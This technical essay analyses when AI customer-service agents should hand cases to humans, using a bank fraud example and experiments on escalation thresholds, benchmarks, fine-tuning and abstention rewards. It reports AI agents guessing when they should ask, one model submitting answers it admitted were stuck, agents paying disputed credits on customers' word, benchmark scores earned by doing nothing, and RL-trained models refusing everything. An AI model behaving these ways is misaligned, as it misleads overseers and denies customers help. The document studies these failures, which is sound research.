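The average cost, including the $1 check, is $20.48, or $3.28 less than escalating at turn 2. The average risk across the two groups is still 2%, and Shaikh proves that new evidence doesn't change such an estimate on average. The check saves money by separating customers the agent can serve at once from a small group well worth a reviewer's time.

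If about half of thieves could pass the check, for instance by tricking account owners into sharing their codes, the check would no longer be worth running, and the agent should escalate at turn 2.

The customer's patience matters as well. If a failed check makes the later handover more annoying, only 5% of honest customers are affected, so the cost of delaying each of them would have to rise from $12 to about $79 before the agent should skip the check. But if the check irritated every honest customer, an extra cost of $3.35 each would cancel the saving. A second or third question could easily add that much, which is a reason to cap the number of questions, as the service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* does.

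### The Taobao experiment

The most detailed evidence on handovers in live service comes from Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment there from 15 to 31 August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled routine chats, and to handle all other chats themselves. It assigned another 345 workers to handle every chat without the agent.

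The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 (5.8%) were routine enough for the AI agent. One algorithm monitored these chats for signs of frustration, and another looked for requests that had moved beyond the agent's abilities. Either could transfer the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over without an alert.

In the group with the AI agent, routine chats were 16.8% shorter, but their average rating was 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days didn't change significantly in the main analysis, but it rose by 2.5 percentage points in an hour-by-hour analysis. The same workers' other chats became slightly faster and were rated 0.09 points higher, possibly because workers switched away from them less often.

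The researchers then sorted 11,069 chats that the AI agent had started according to whether a worker took over and why. They compared each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
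| Algorithm detected frustration | 954 | 40.8% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker chose to take over | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.858 |

(The durations are the paper's own percentages, which it takes directly from a model of the logarithm of duration. An exact conversion gives about 21%, 50% and 10% longer, and 48% shorter.)

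When the AI agent ran into a technical problem, a worker could take over and match the quality of an all-human chat, though the chat took longer. Workers were much less successful when they took over after the algorithm had detected frustration. Chats that workers took over on their own initiative had ratings between those of the other two kinds of takeover and, if anything, fewer repeat contacts.

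About two-thirds of the fall in ratings, weighted by the number of chats, came from chats that nobody took over. Those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues suspect the customers disliked the agent's communication style. A company that used low ratings to decide when to escalate would therefore send workers many problems that the agent could solve.

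### Why late handovers went badly

This may be partly because workers tried less hard with frustrated customers. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. A language model that scored the transcripts rated 44% of these workers as proactive, compared with 58% after technical escalations. It also gave them lower scores for seeking information and offering solutions, but about the same score for empathy. Human annotators who checked a sample mostly agreed with the model's scores.

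Wang and colleagues attribute this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. Pay may have contributed too. Alibaba paid workers by volume for routine chats, without the quality bonus it paid for other chats, so they had little financial reason to spend longer on an angry customer. Co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for workers who specialise in these cases (Tuck School of Business, *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*).

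Some of the evidence that workers put less effort into chats with frustrated customers is weaker than it looks. Workers accounted for 43% of the exchanges in those chats and 65% in technical ones, but frustration alerts came later, when the AI agent had already handled more of the conversation. The differences in reply times were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers' main explanation is timing. Technical escalations and those that workers initiated came earlier, when customers were less upset. This fits the results, but the experiment randomised only which workers had the AI agent, not when handovers happened, so the evidence is strongest for the overall effects on routine and other chats.

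To get the results by type of escalation, the researchers tried to match each chat with the AI agent to an all-human chat with a similar issue, customer, worker and opening message. They couldn't match on how the conversation would develop. Some customers who became frustrated with the AI agent would have become frustrated with a person too, and their matched partners may have been easier to please. The drop of 0.928 points probably reflects both the effect of the AI agent and this difference between customers. It is also based on only 446 ratings across both groups, since most customers didn't leave one. To measure the effect of timing, a company could randomly vary how early its frustration alert triggers a handover.

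The technology has also improved since May 2024, when Alibaba built its agent to follow scripted procedures. Sixty-five percent of the matched chats ended with a worker taking over. A current model would probably have fewer technical problems, but the way customers and workers behave after a bad start is less likely to have changed.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about fraud. Many of the chats were about payments, but the company's "risk" category made up less than 4% of each type. The researchers measured speed, repeat contacts and ratings, not whether anyone prevented a theft or wrongly blocked a customer. A frustration alert can help an honest customer who loses patience with security questions, but a bank still needs the risk estimate to detect a calm thief.

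### What should travel with the case

A reviewer who receives only a transcript has to work out what the agent was worried about. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends sending a readable summary of the conversation, the customer's details and every action the agent took or attempted, so that customers never have to repeat themselves. A doubtful payment also needs the reason for the doubt. If the customer in the running case fails the identity check, the handover might contain:

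- **Request:** Change the email address and send $2,000 to a new payee.
- **Actions taken:** The agent prepared the email change but didn't save it. The payment is on hold. The agent sent one code to the registered phone, and the customer entered it wrongly.
- **Evidence from the bank's records:** The account has never paid this payee, and the device is unfamiliar.
- **Statements from the customer:** The phone is new and the payment is for rent.
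- **Reason for doubt:** The two requests came together and the check failed. The estimated risk of fraud is 20%.
- **Suggested next step:** Call the number that was on file before today.

The customer's statements need their own line because a summary can present a claim as a fact. If "says the phone is new" becomes "has a new phone", the reviewer may treat a thief's explanation as something the bank has verified. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to prevent such errors. The system combined computer logs with a worker's written account, recorded the source of each fact and flagged contradictions. Across 13 interrupted tasks, its reports contained much less misinformation than those of a language model that summarised the same material directly, and the researchers estimated that both kinds of report were about equally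 useful. They scored only the reports and did not test whether the system helped anyone resume the work.

Bishop and colleagues cite research in which medical errors fell significantly after hospitals introduced I-PASS, a standard format for handing over patients between shifts.

A structured note should accompany the full conversation, not replace it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models continued work that another model had started. In some of the 739 tasks, for example, the earlier model had already updated an order's address, and its successor had to avoid doing so again. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of tasks with only the latest part of the transcript, 52.1% with a structured note of the same length, and 57.9% with the full history. All six models did best with the full history. A human reviewer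 has less time to read the full history, so the note should come first and link to the relevant messages.

*Handoff Debt* (2026), which studies interrupted programming tasks, gives an example of a note that separates facts recorded by software from the previous agent's own account. The software lists the changed files and the latest test result, while the agent describes what it is still unsure of and recommends a next action. A bank could likewise have its software list the actions taken, so that an agent that misremembers saving the email change can't mislead the reviewer.

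*Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a support screen that shows the query, the conversation, the agent's attempted reply and the evidence behind it. Support staff mark what went wrong on the same screen, and developers can use those corrections to improve the system.

### Warm and cold transfers

In a warm transfer, the first agent stays with the customer, introduces the specialist and explains the case. In a cold transfer, the agent puts the customer in the specialist's queue and leaves. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, model the choice between them. In their model, a front-line worker, the "gatekeeper", has a list of possible solutions. After each failed attempt, the gatekeeper can try the next solution or make a warm or cold transfer.

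A warm transfer takes more of the gatekeeper's time than a cold one but less of the specialist's, because the gatekeeper introduces the case. Suppose a cold transfer adds six minutes to the work of a specialist whose time is worth $40 an hour, which comes to $4. The gatekeeper's time is worth 50 cents a minute, and an introduction takes three minutes. If a specialist is free, a warm transfer costs $1.50 and is the better choice. If the gatekeeper would first have to wait ten minutes for a specialist, it costs $6.50, and a cold transfer is cheaper. Waiting costs less when no other customer needs the gatekeeper, which strengthens the case for a warm transfer.

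The best policy can depend on the number of failed attempts, whether another customer has arrived and whether a specialist is free. But it usually works to transfer after a fixed number of attempts, set separately for each combination of arrivals and availability. This rule was optimal in over 95% of the randomly generated cases that Dada and colleagues tried, and its average shortfall from the best policy was tiny.

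The model assumes that chatbots, by contrast, can only make cold transfers and will try every solution they know first because their time costs almost nothing. Both assumptions suit older chatbots better than current agents. The Taobao results suggest that trying everything first can be a mistake even when the agent's time is free, because the customer may be frustrated by the time a person takes over.

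Current agents can also do much of what a warm transfer requires. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that pass the conversation or an AI-written summary to the person taking over. An AI agent can stay in the chat while it serves other customers, so the reasoning behind the gatekeeper model implies that it should nearly always make a warm transfer. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, customers preferred warm transfers even when that meant a longer wait.

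Sending a summary doesn't guarantee that the reviewer reads or understands it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* found no sign in the three products' documentation that they check whether the reviewer has done either. Before the software releases a high-risk payment, the bank could require the reviewer to record how they resolved the agent's stated doubt.

Some reviews can proceed without the customer in the chat. If the next step is to call the old phone number or check device records, the agent can keep the payment on hold, tell the customer when to expect a decision and end the conversation. A live transfer makes more sense when the reviewer needs to question the customer directly, for example because a scammer may be coaching the account owner.

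## How language models escalate, and what prompting and fine-tuning change

If a company tells a language model that it may hand cases over but not when, the model applies its own threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose cost rule appeared earlier, measured those thresholds in eight models and then tried to change them.

### Measuring a model's threshold

The models worked on four tasks built from records of what people had actually done:

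- whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking
- whether a lender approved a loan application
- whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer rated more highly

Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction, with one sentence of reasoning. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The first message usually included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This gave every model the same evidence about how reliable a prediction was, so differences in their escalation rates mostly reflected different thresholds for escalating.

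The researchers plotted each model's escalation rate against the accuracy of its predictions and fitted a straight line. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation. The thresholds used so far were stated as risk, which is 100% minus accuracy, so the 1.1% risk of fraud in the running case corresponds to an accuracy of 98.9%.

| Family | Implicit thresholds |
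|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56%; 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 91%; mini: 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92%; 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100%; Small 24B: 85% |

A threshold above 100% means the line never falls to 50%, so the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 percentage points higher than the smaller one's, while the larger GPT-5 model's was 38 points lower. The straight line is a rough summary, because some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

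None of these thresholds would suit the running case. An agent with a threshold of 53% would usually act on a request with a 40% risk of fraud, and one with a threshold over 100% would send most honest customers to a reviewer. Thresholds measured on hotel bookings may not apply to payments, but a bank can run the same test on its own agent. It could present the same request many times with a stated fraud risk of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%, and count how often the agent escalates at each level.

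The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the signal. If a model escalates 30% of loan cases both without a signal and when the signal implies 85% accuracy, its inferred self-estimate is 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions. The method assumes that removing the signal doesn't change the threshold. A model that becomes more cautious without the signal would look underconfident even if its self-estimate were right.

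### Stating the costs

The simplest way to change a model's escalation threshold is to tell it how bad errors are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, the model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

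| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The top row makes the models look worse than they were because they weren't told the cost ratio used to score them. Comparing the second and fourth rows is more useful. Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed its behaviour when it was told the costs but had no room to reason about them. With more reasoning but no cost information, its predictions became more accurate, but it escalated less. The reasoning results are less certain because those runs used 50 cases per condition instead of 250.

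Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was wrong, although the prompt supplied both the accuracy and the costs. A bank that puts its own costs into the agent's instructions should therefore test whether the agent applies them.

### What the fine-tuned model learned

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example inputs paired with the outputs it should produce. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used it to train Qwen3.5-9B to write out a short calculation. The model reads the accuracy from the signal, subtracts it from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result is above 1. At 91% accuracy, a cost ratio of 4 gives 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model acts, while a ratio of 20 gives 1.8, so it escalates.

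The training examples covered three of the four tasks, with cost ratios from 2 to 50 and several ways of describing the costs. The tests covered all four tasks, each with three descriptions of the costs. The fine-tuned model chose correctly every time in eleven of these twelve tests and 98.3% of the time in the other. It scored 100% on the film task, which was not in the training examples, so it had learned a general procedure.

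The researchers then removed the accuracy signal. The model still wrote out the calculation and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. On the hotel and loan tasks, its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%.

That figure overstates the model's ability, because at extreme cost ratios almost any guess about accuracy leads to the right decision. Suppose the model makes up an accuracy of 80%. At a ratio of 50, it calculates 0.2 × 50 = 10 and escalates, which is correct unless the true accuracy is above 98%. At a ratio of 2, it calculates 0.4 and acts, which is correct unless the true accuracy is below 50%. At a ratio of 4, it calculates 0.8 and acts, which is wrong whenever the true accuracy is below 75%. In the actual results, only 48% to 68% of the model's decisions at a ratio of 4 were correct.

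Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. If it had learned to judge its own reliability, it would have given lower figures for the cases it was likely to get wrong. A bank that trained its agent this way would still need a sound risk estimate from elsewhere, such as a fraud classifier. The agent would apply the same arithmetic to a bad estimate, such as the inflated classifier scores in Sharma's experiment.

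A bank that has a reliable estimate and a fixed table of costs hardly needs fine-tuning for this step, because ordinary code can make the comparison without mistakes. Training is more useful for tasks that code handles badly, such as recognising from a conversation that a request is ambiguous or that a customer's claim needs checking.

### What benchmarks count as a correct transfer

In most public tests of customer-service agents, whether to transfer a customer depends on whether the agent can handle the request. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Under the shop's policy, the agent should transfer a customer only if the request "cannot be handled within the scope of your actions". The agent must refuse requests that break the policy, and must get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing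 any record.

If a bank copied this rule, its agent would never escalate the running case. The agent has tools for changing an email address and sending money, so both requests are within its scope, and a thief would confirm them.

The scoring can also hide bad decisions about transfers. The predecessor of this benchmark, *τ-bench* (2024), mainly checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. When the agent should refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that transferred every customer immediately would probably have done about as well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies the same refusal tasks in the current version as the ones where scoring an agent's results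 and scoring its behaviour give different answers.

Checking behaviour as well as results can change a score a great deal. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voice agents leave the database in the right state, and also whether they follow company policy, keep to the facts and say details such as confirmation codes correctly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database in the right state in 74% of conversations but passed all the accuracy checks in only 47%.

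Other tests are meant to grade the transfer itself. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) has a separate outcome, "appropriately transferred", alongside success, partial success and failure. Deciding which transfers are appropriate remains hard. The instructions in *MM-tau-p²* (2026) count a transfer as a success only if the customer needed something outside the agent's control, not if the agent merely failed to find a solution. But an automated grader accepted transfers as necessary when the agent had tried several steps and had nothing left to try.

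Whether an agent should escalate can also depend on the customer's wishes. *XYEval* (2026) includes a telecoms conversation in which a customer whose picture messages don't work asks for a person. The agent persuades the customer to try several more settings, and transfers the call only after those fail and the customer insists. A benchmark that scores agents on fixing the phone favours this persistence, but a company that promises a person on request would count it as a failure.

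Scores from different dates may not be comparable either. The March 2026 release of *τ²-Bench* changed the scoring of the shop's tasks and edited some tasks without renaming them, so *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares results only within a single release.

### Giving up too early, and guessing instead of asking

*Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that the main failure on the telecoms tasks is giving up too early. The paper tests JevAct, a system that checks an agent's transfers before they happen. A second model reads the conversation, identifies the customer's problem and goes through a list of troubleshooting steps. If the agent has neither tried nor ruled out a required step, JevAct discards the transfer and tells the agent which steps remain. The agent can revise once, after which its next message goes through unchecked.

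The list has to show a step as unfinished if its topic never came up. Without that instruction, the step "enable roaming unless the customer isn't travelling" looked complete even though nobody had asked whether the customer was abroad.

All eight agents improved. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, and for the newer Opus 5.5 it rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. JevAct also checked other actions, such as changes to a customer's account, so the transfer check may not explain all of the improvement. The improvement disappeared when a different language model played the customer. This is a serious weakness because a real company's customers differ from both simulated ones.

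A check like this can also block good transfers. In offline tests on the airline tasks, it flagged 26% of the transfers in conversations the agent had otherwise handled correctly, so the researchers turned it off for those tasks. A bank would need to exempt transfers to a human over suspected fraud. Otherwise, the check could send the agent back to finish a payment it was right to stop.

In other tests, agents make the opposite mistake and guess when they should ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts removed, obscured or made contradictory. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a fact only if asked about it. The table shows the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

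| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts obtained | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. All four models now have successors, but the different ways they failed are still useful for diagnosing an agent. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. In 45% of its failures classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Better estimates of uncertainty would help a model that doesn't notice missing information, but one that notices and still proceeds needs a different threshold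 for acting.

Trinh and colleagues score questions with the harmonic mean of the last two columns, which is low if either is low. An agent that asked 50 questions to obtain four of five missing facts would score only 14.5%, so asking about everything wouldn't earn a high score. A bank could combine the recall and precision of its agent's escalations in the same way, but the score wouldn't reflect how serious each kind of error is.

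Agents also tend to guess in banking tasks. In the simulated bank built by Shi and colleagues, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks. Inefficient searches and unjustified assumptions about unclear requests accounted for about 23% of the failures, and too much trust in customers' claims for about 4%. In one task, the bank's system showed a disputed transaction was still under review. The customer then said the bank had approved every dispute, and many agents paid the credits without checking.

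### Training examples that turn on one fact

To train an agent on ambiguous cases, a bank has to label each case with the right action, and past outcomes alone give the wrong labels. Suppose the bank has 1,000 requests, each for $2,000 and with a 5% risk of fraud. If it labels them by what happened, 950 get "act" and 50 get "escalate", and a model trained to give the more likely label will always act. At the earlier prices, acting on all of them costs $100,000, while escalating all of them costs $29,400. The bank can use the outcomes to train the risk estimate, but it has to choose the action label by comparing the costs of acting and escalating at that level of risk.

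Fraud specialists can supply labels where the bank has no reliable estimate. They should see only what the agent could have seen at the time, because a specialist who knows that the customer turned out to be a thief is likely to read warning signs into the case. Specialists can also help find gaps in the examples. Atreya and colleagues report that NatWest's experts took part in several rounds of testing its triage agent, and that their feedback was used to improve the model.

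Several specialists should label each difficult case independently. If three out of five would escalate, the bank can keep the split by including the case five times in the training data, with three "escalate" labels and two "act" labels. A majority vote would record the case as a clear escalation. The split measures how much specialists disagree, not the risk of fraud, so the bank must not enter a 60% vote to escalate in the cost formula as a 60% risk.

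If every training example with a new payee ends in an escalation, the model may learn to escalate all new payees. To help prevent such shortcuts, the bank can create paired cases by changing one fact at a time and labeling each version. The table starts with a version of the running case that has a 5% risk of fraud and that the agent should escalate.

| Change to the case | Right action | What the model should learn |
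|---|---|---|
| The payment is $20 instead of $2,000 | Act | The sum at stake affects the threshold |
| The bank's records show that the owner confirmed both requests by phone | Act | Verified evidence can settle the doubt |
| The customer says that the bank has already confirmed both requests | Escalate | A claim is not a record |
| The customer is friendly instead of curt | Escalate | Tone doesn't settle who the customer is |

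DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju applied the same idea to costs. The cost ratio varied across their training examples, so the model had to use the ratio given in each one and couldn't memorise a single threshold.

Trinh and colleagues offer a way to check that the changed fact is decisive. They kept a task only if models almost always failed without the missing facts and at least one model came close to a 90% success rate with them. Each task also went through five or six rounds of human review. A bank could show the two versions of a case to different specialists and discard the pair if the labels differ but the specialists choose the same action for both.

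Pairs also distort the base rate. If half the training examples end in escalation but only 5% of live requests should, the model may escalate far too often. The bank can add enough ordinary requests to restore the real proportions, or adjust the escalation threshold after training using a sample of live requests.

### Corrections from live work

Reviewers produce new examples every day, but most companies don't record them in a form that a model can learn from. Airbnb tested a way to do so, described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Forty support workers in a messaging channel received two AI-suggested replies to a customer's message. While handling the case, they recorded four things:

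- which reply they preferred, and how strongly
- whether they used it, and why
- whether the documents behind it were relevant
- what information was missing

Each worker did this for about 11 cases a day, and the pilot collected more than 5,000 cases. The workers remained as productive as colleagues who weren't recording anything. Retraining had taken three months because separate annotators worked through old conversations in spreadsheets. The new process cut that to weeks.

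The live labels were also more reliable. Human and AI checkers looked for conflicts between each label and what the worker had told the customer. For judgements of document relevance, the agreement score was 0.92 for live labels and 0.44 for the older ones. For preferences between replies, the scores were 0.83 and 0.64.

Models trained on the live labels found relevant documents more often. Their replies scored 0.713 for helpfulness, compared with 0.691 after training on the older labels and 0.658 before training on either set. The choice of labels made a modest difference, so training on the company's own cases with either set accounted for much of the improvement.

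In a separate test on about 2,000 cases, workers who labeled missing information during the conversation reached 76.5% agreement, compared with 63.9% for those who did it afterwards. The other labels were about as good when workers added them later. A fraud reviewer could therefore record the missing fact while deciding the case and add the other labels after the conversation.

The training in Airbnb's pilot covered suggested replies and document searches, not escalation. A bank could adapt the form to ask reviewers whether the agent should have handled the case, which fact decided it, and whether the agent could have obtained that fact itself. If reviewers often write that a single call to the old phone number decided the case, giving the agent a tool to make that call may work better than retraining the model.

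Like the reviewers' records discussed earlier, these corrections cover only escalated cases. They show which handoffs were unnecessary but not when the agent helped a thief instead of escalating, so an agent retrained on them alone could become steadily less cautious.

### Copying past decisions, including the mistakes

A bank with years of case files can get examples more cheaply from its staff's past decisions. But a model trained to imitate those decisions also learns any mistakes the staff made. Even in *Act or Escalate?*, the "correct" answer to a loan application was the lender's decision, whether or not the borrower would have repaid, so a model that repeated every mistake the lender made could score 100%.

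Consistent labelling mistakes do more damage than random ones. In the earlier example, reviewers missed 10% of account takeovers and 90% of coached scams. If they miss takeovers more or less at random, nine in ten similar takeovers are labelled correctly, so a model that learns the usual decision can do better than the reviewers whose labels it was trained on. But coached scams are usually labelled "genuine", so the model will learn to release the money. Adding more labellers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

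Old files also leave out the circumstances of each decision. A worker who approved a payment because the queue was long leaves the same record as one who approved it after careful checks. If the bank escalated less on busy days, a model trained on them will learn a threshold that reflects staffing levels as well as the evidence.

Zhao and colleagues found a related problem at Airbnb. When they trained a model on the replies that workers clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Workers' actual use of replies was a useful check on their stated preferences. When the training data included only preferred replies that workers had also used, both scores rose above the starting point, helpfulness to 0.718 and citation to 0.137.

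The best check on a past fraud decision is its outcome. If a victim later reported a payment as stolen, the bank should change the label from "genuine" to "fraud", whatever the reviewer decided. The bank can't correct wrongful refusals as easily, because it may never learn that a blocked payment was genuine. A model trained on files corrected only for reported fraud will therefore repeat the reviewers' unnecessary refusals but fewer of their unsafe approvals. To find the unnecessary refusals, the bank would have to investigate a sample of blocked payments, for instance by contacting the account owners.

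## Reinforcement learning with a reward for handing over

A model trained to imitate past staff decisions learns the staff's mistakes along with their skill. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes many attempts at each task, a program scores the result of each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent therefore learns whichever escalation policy earns the most reward, even if the company meant to teach a different one.

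### Why rewarding success teaches guessing

The usual reward for tasks with checkable answers is 1 for success and 0 for anything else. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.05, so guessing is always better than admitting uncertainty. If a bank rewarded its agent this way for completing genuine requests, the agent would learn to send the $2,000 in the running case at almost any risk of fraud.

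A three-way reward removes this incentive. The model earns +1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then earns *p* − L(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when:

p > L/(1 + L)

This is Chow's rule in the form of a reward. To get a threshold *t*, the developer sets L to *t*/(1 − *t*):

| Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Penalty L |
|---|---|
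| 50% | 1 |
| 82% | 4.6 |
| 98.9% (the running case) | 90 |
| 99% | 99 |

At a threshold of 99%, one mistake cancels out 99 successes.

### Stating the penalty, and training with it

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that stating the penalty in the prompt, without training, rarely made models abstain. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. On 1,273 medical questions, none abstained. The main exceptions came on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% with no penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong answer.

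Newer models hold back more often, but still not at the right rate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that in cases where agents should decline to act, Claude Opus 4.7 abstained properly 79% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65% and GPT-5.5 61%. The benchmark counts silently doing nothing as a failure. Counting it as a success would raise the scores to 86%, 83% and 76%, but the customer would still have no one handling the request.

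A prompt can also raise the abstention rate without making the model sensitive to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the increase to 91% alone did not show that the models were weighing the risk.

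Training has a stronger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. Mohamadi and colleagues applied the three-way reward to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty:

- **L = 0:** The model almost never abstained, and about 15% of its answers were wrong.
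- **L = 1:** It abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its error rate fell to a few per cent.
- **L = 10:** It abstained on over 95% of the harder puzzles. Partway through training it was also refusing 97% of the easier ones, but it later recovered.
- **L = 20:** It refused everything.

The researchers also tried to train one model on competition mathematics to handle all penalties, by stating the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. This is a serious drawback for a bank, because its threshold for handing over depends on the sum at stake, and training a separate agent for every range of payments would be impractical.

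### How training can end in refusing everything

The model with a penalty of 20 may have refused everything because of a general weakness in this kind of training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens.

Reinforcement learning often includes a pull towards the original model, so that training doesn't damage its other abilities. The objective subtracts a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining, *v* the log-odds of answering, and *v*₀ the original log-odds. In each training step, the push on *v* is proportional to:

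a(1 − a) × [average reward for answering − β(v − v₀)]

Here β sets the strength of the pull toward the model's starting point. Inside the brackets, the pull grows as the model moves away from that point. But the factor in front multiplies both the reward and the pull, and it shrinks from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000. By the time the model refuses nearly everything, both have little effect in bringing it back.

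A simulation in the paper shows why this can happen to questions the model can answer. Half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%. An easy question earns 0.45 on average and a hard one loses 3.4, so answering everything earns about −1.48. Answering only the easy half would earn 0.23. But at first the losses on hard questions dominate training, and the model becomes less likely to answer any question. A developer would see the average reward rise from −1.48 towards 0, the reward for refusing everything, and might think that training was going well.

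Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse, and removing any one of them prevents it in the models they analyse:

- Answering every question loses reward on average, which means that the average chance of being right is below the threshold.
- The questions share the same limited mechanism for deciding whether to answer, so a push against hard questions also affects easy ones.
- Abstention is an action that the model can choose during training.

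A bank could meet the first condition by accident. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, acting on all of them is right 99% of the time, just above the 98.9% threshold in the running example. But developers often add fraud cases to a training set because real ones are rare. If 10% of the training cases were fraudulent, acting on all of them would get a strongly negative reward, and the agent could learn to escalate every request.

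The experiments used short trivia questions and Qwen2.5 models. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. Its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had not removed the knowledge. In a control run, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. In a single run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000. The researchers chose training questions that met the first condition and made the model's first token a forced choice between answering and refusing. They didn't test refusals in free text or an agent's calls to an escalation tool.

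Results on medical questions fit the theory but don't prove it. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two models with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. The smaller model was right 47% of the time before training and abstained on 78% of questions afterward. The larger was right 68% of the time before training and abstained on 16% afterward. When abstaining earned a bonus of 0.3, the smaller model abstained on every question and the larger on 41%.

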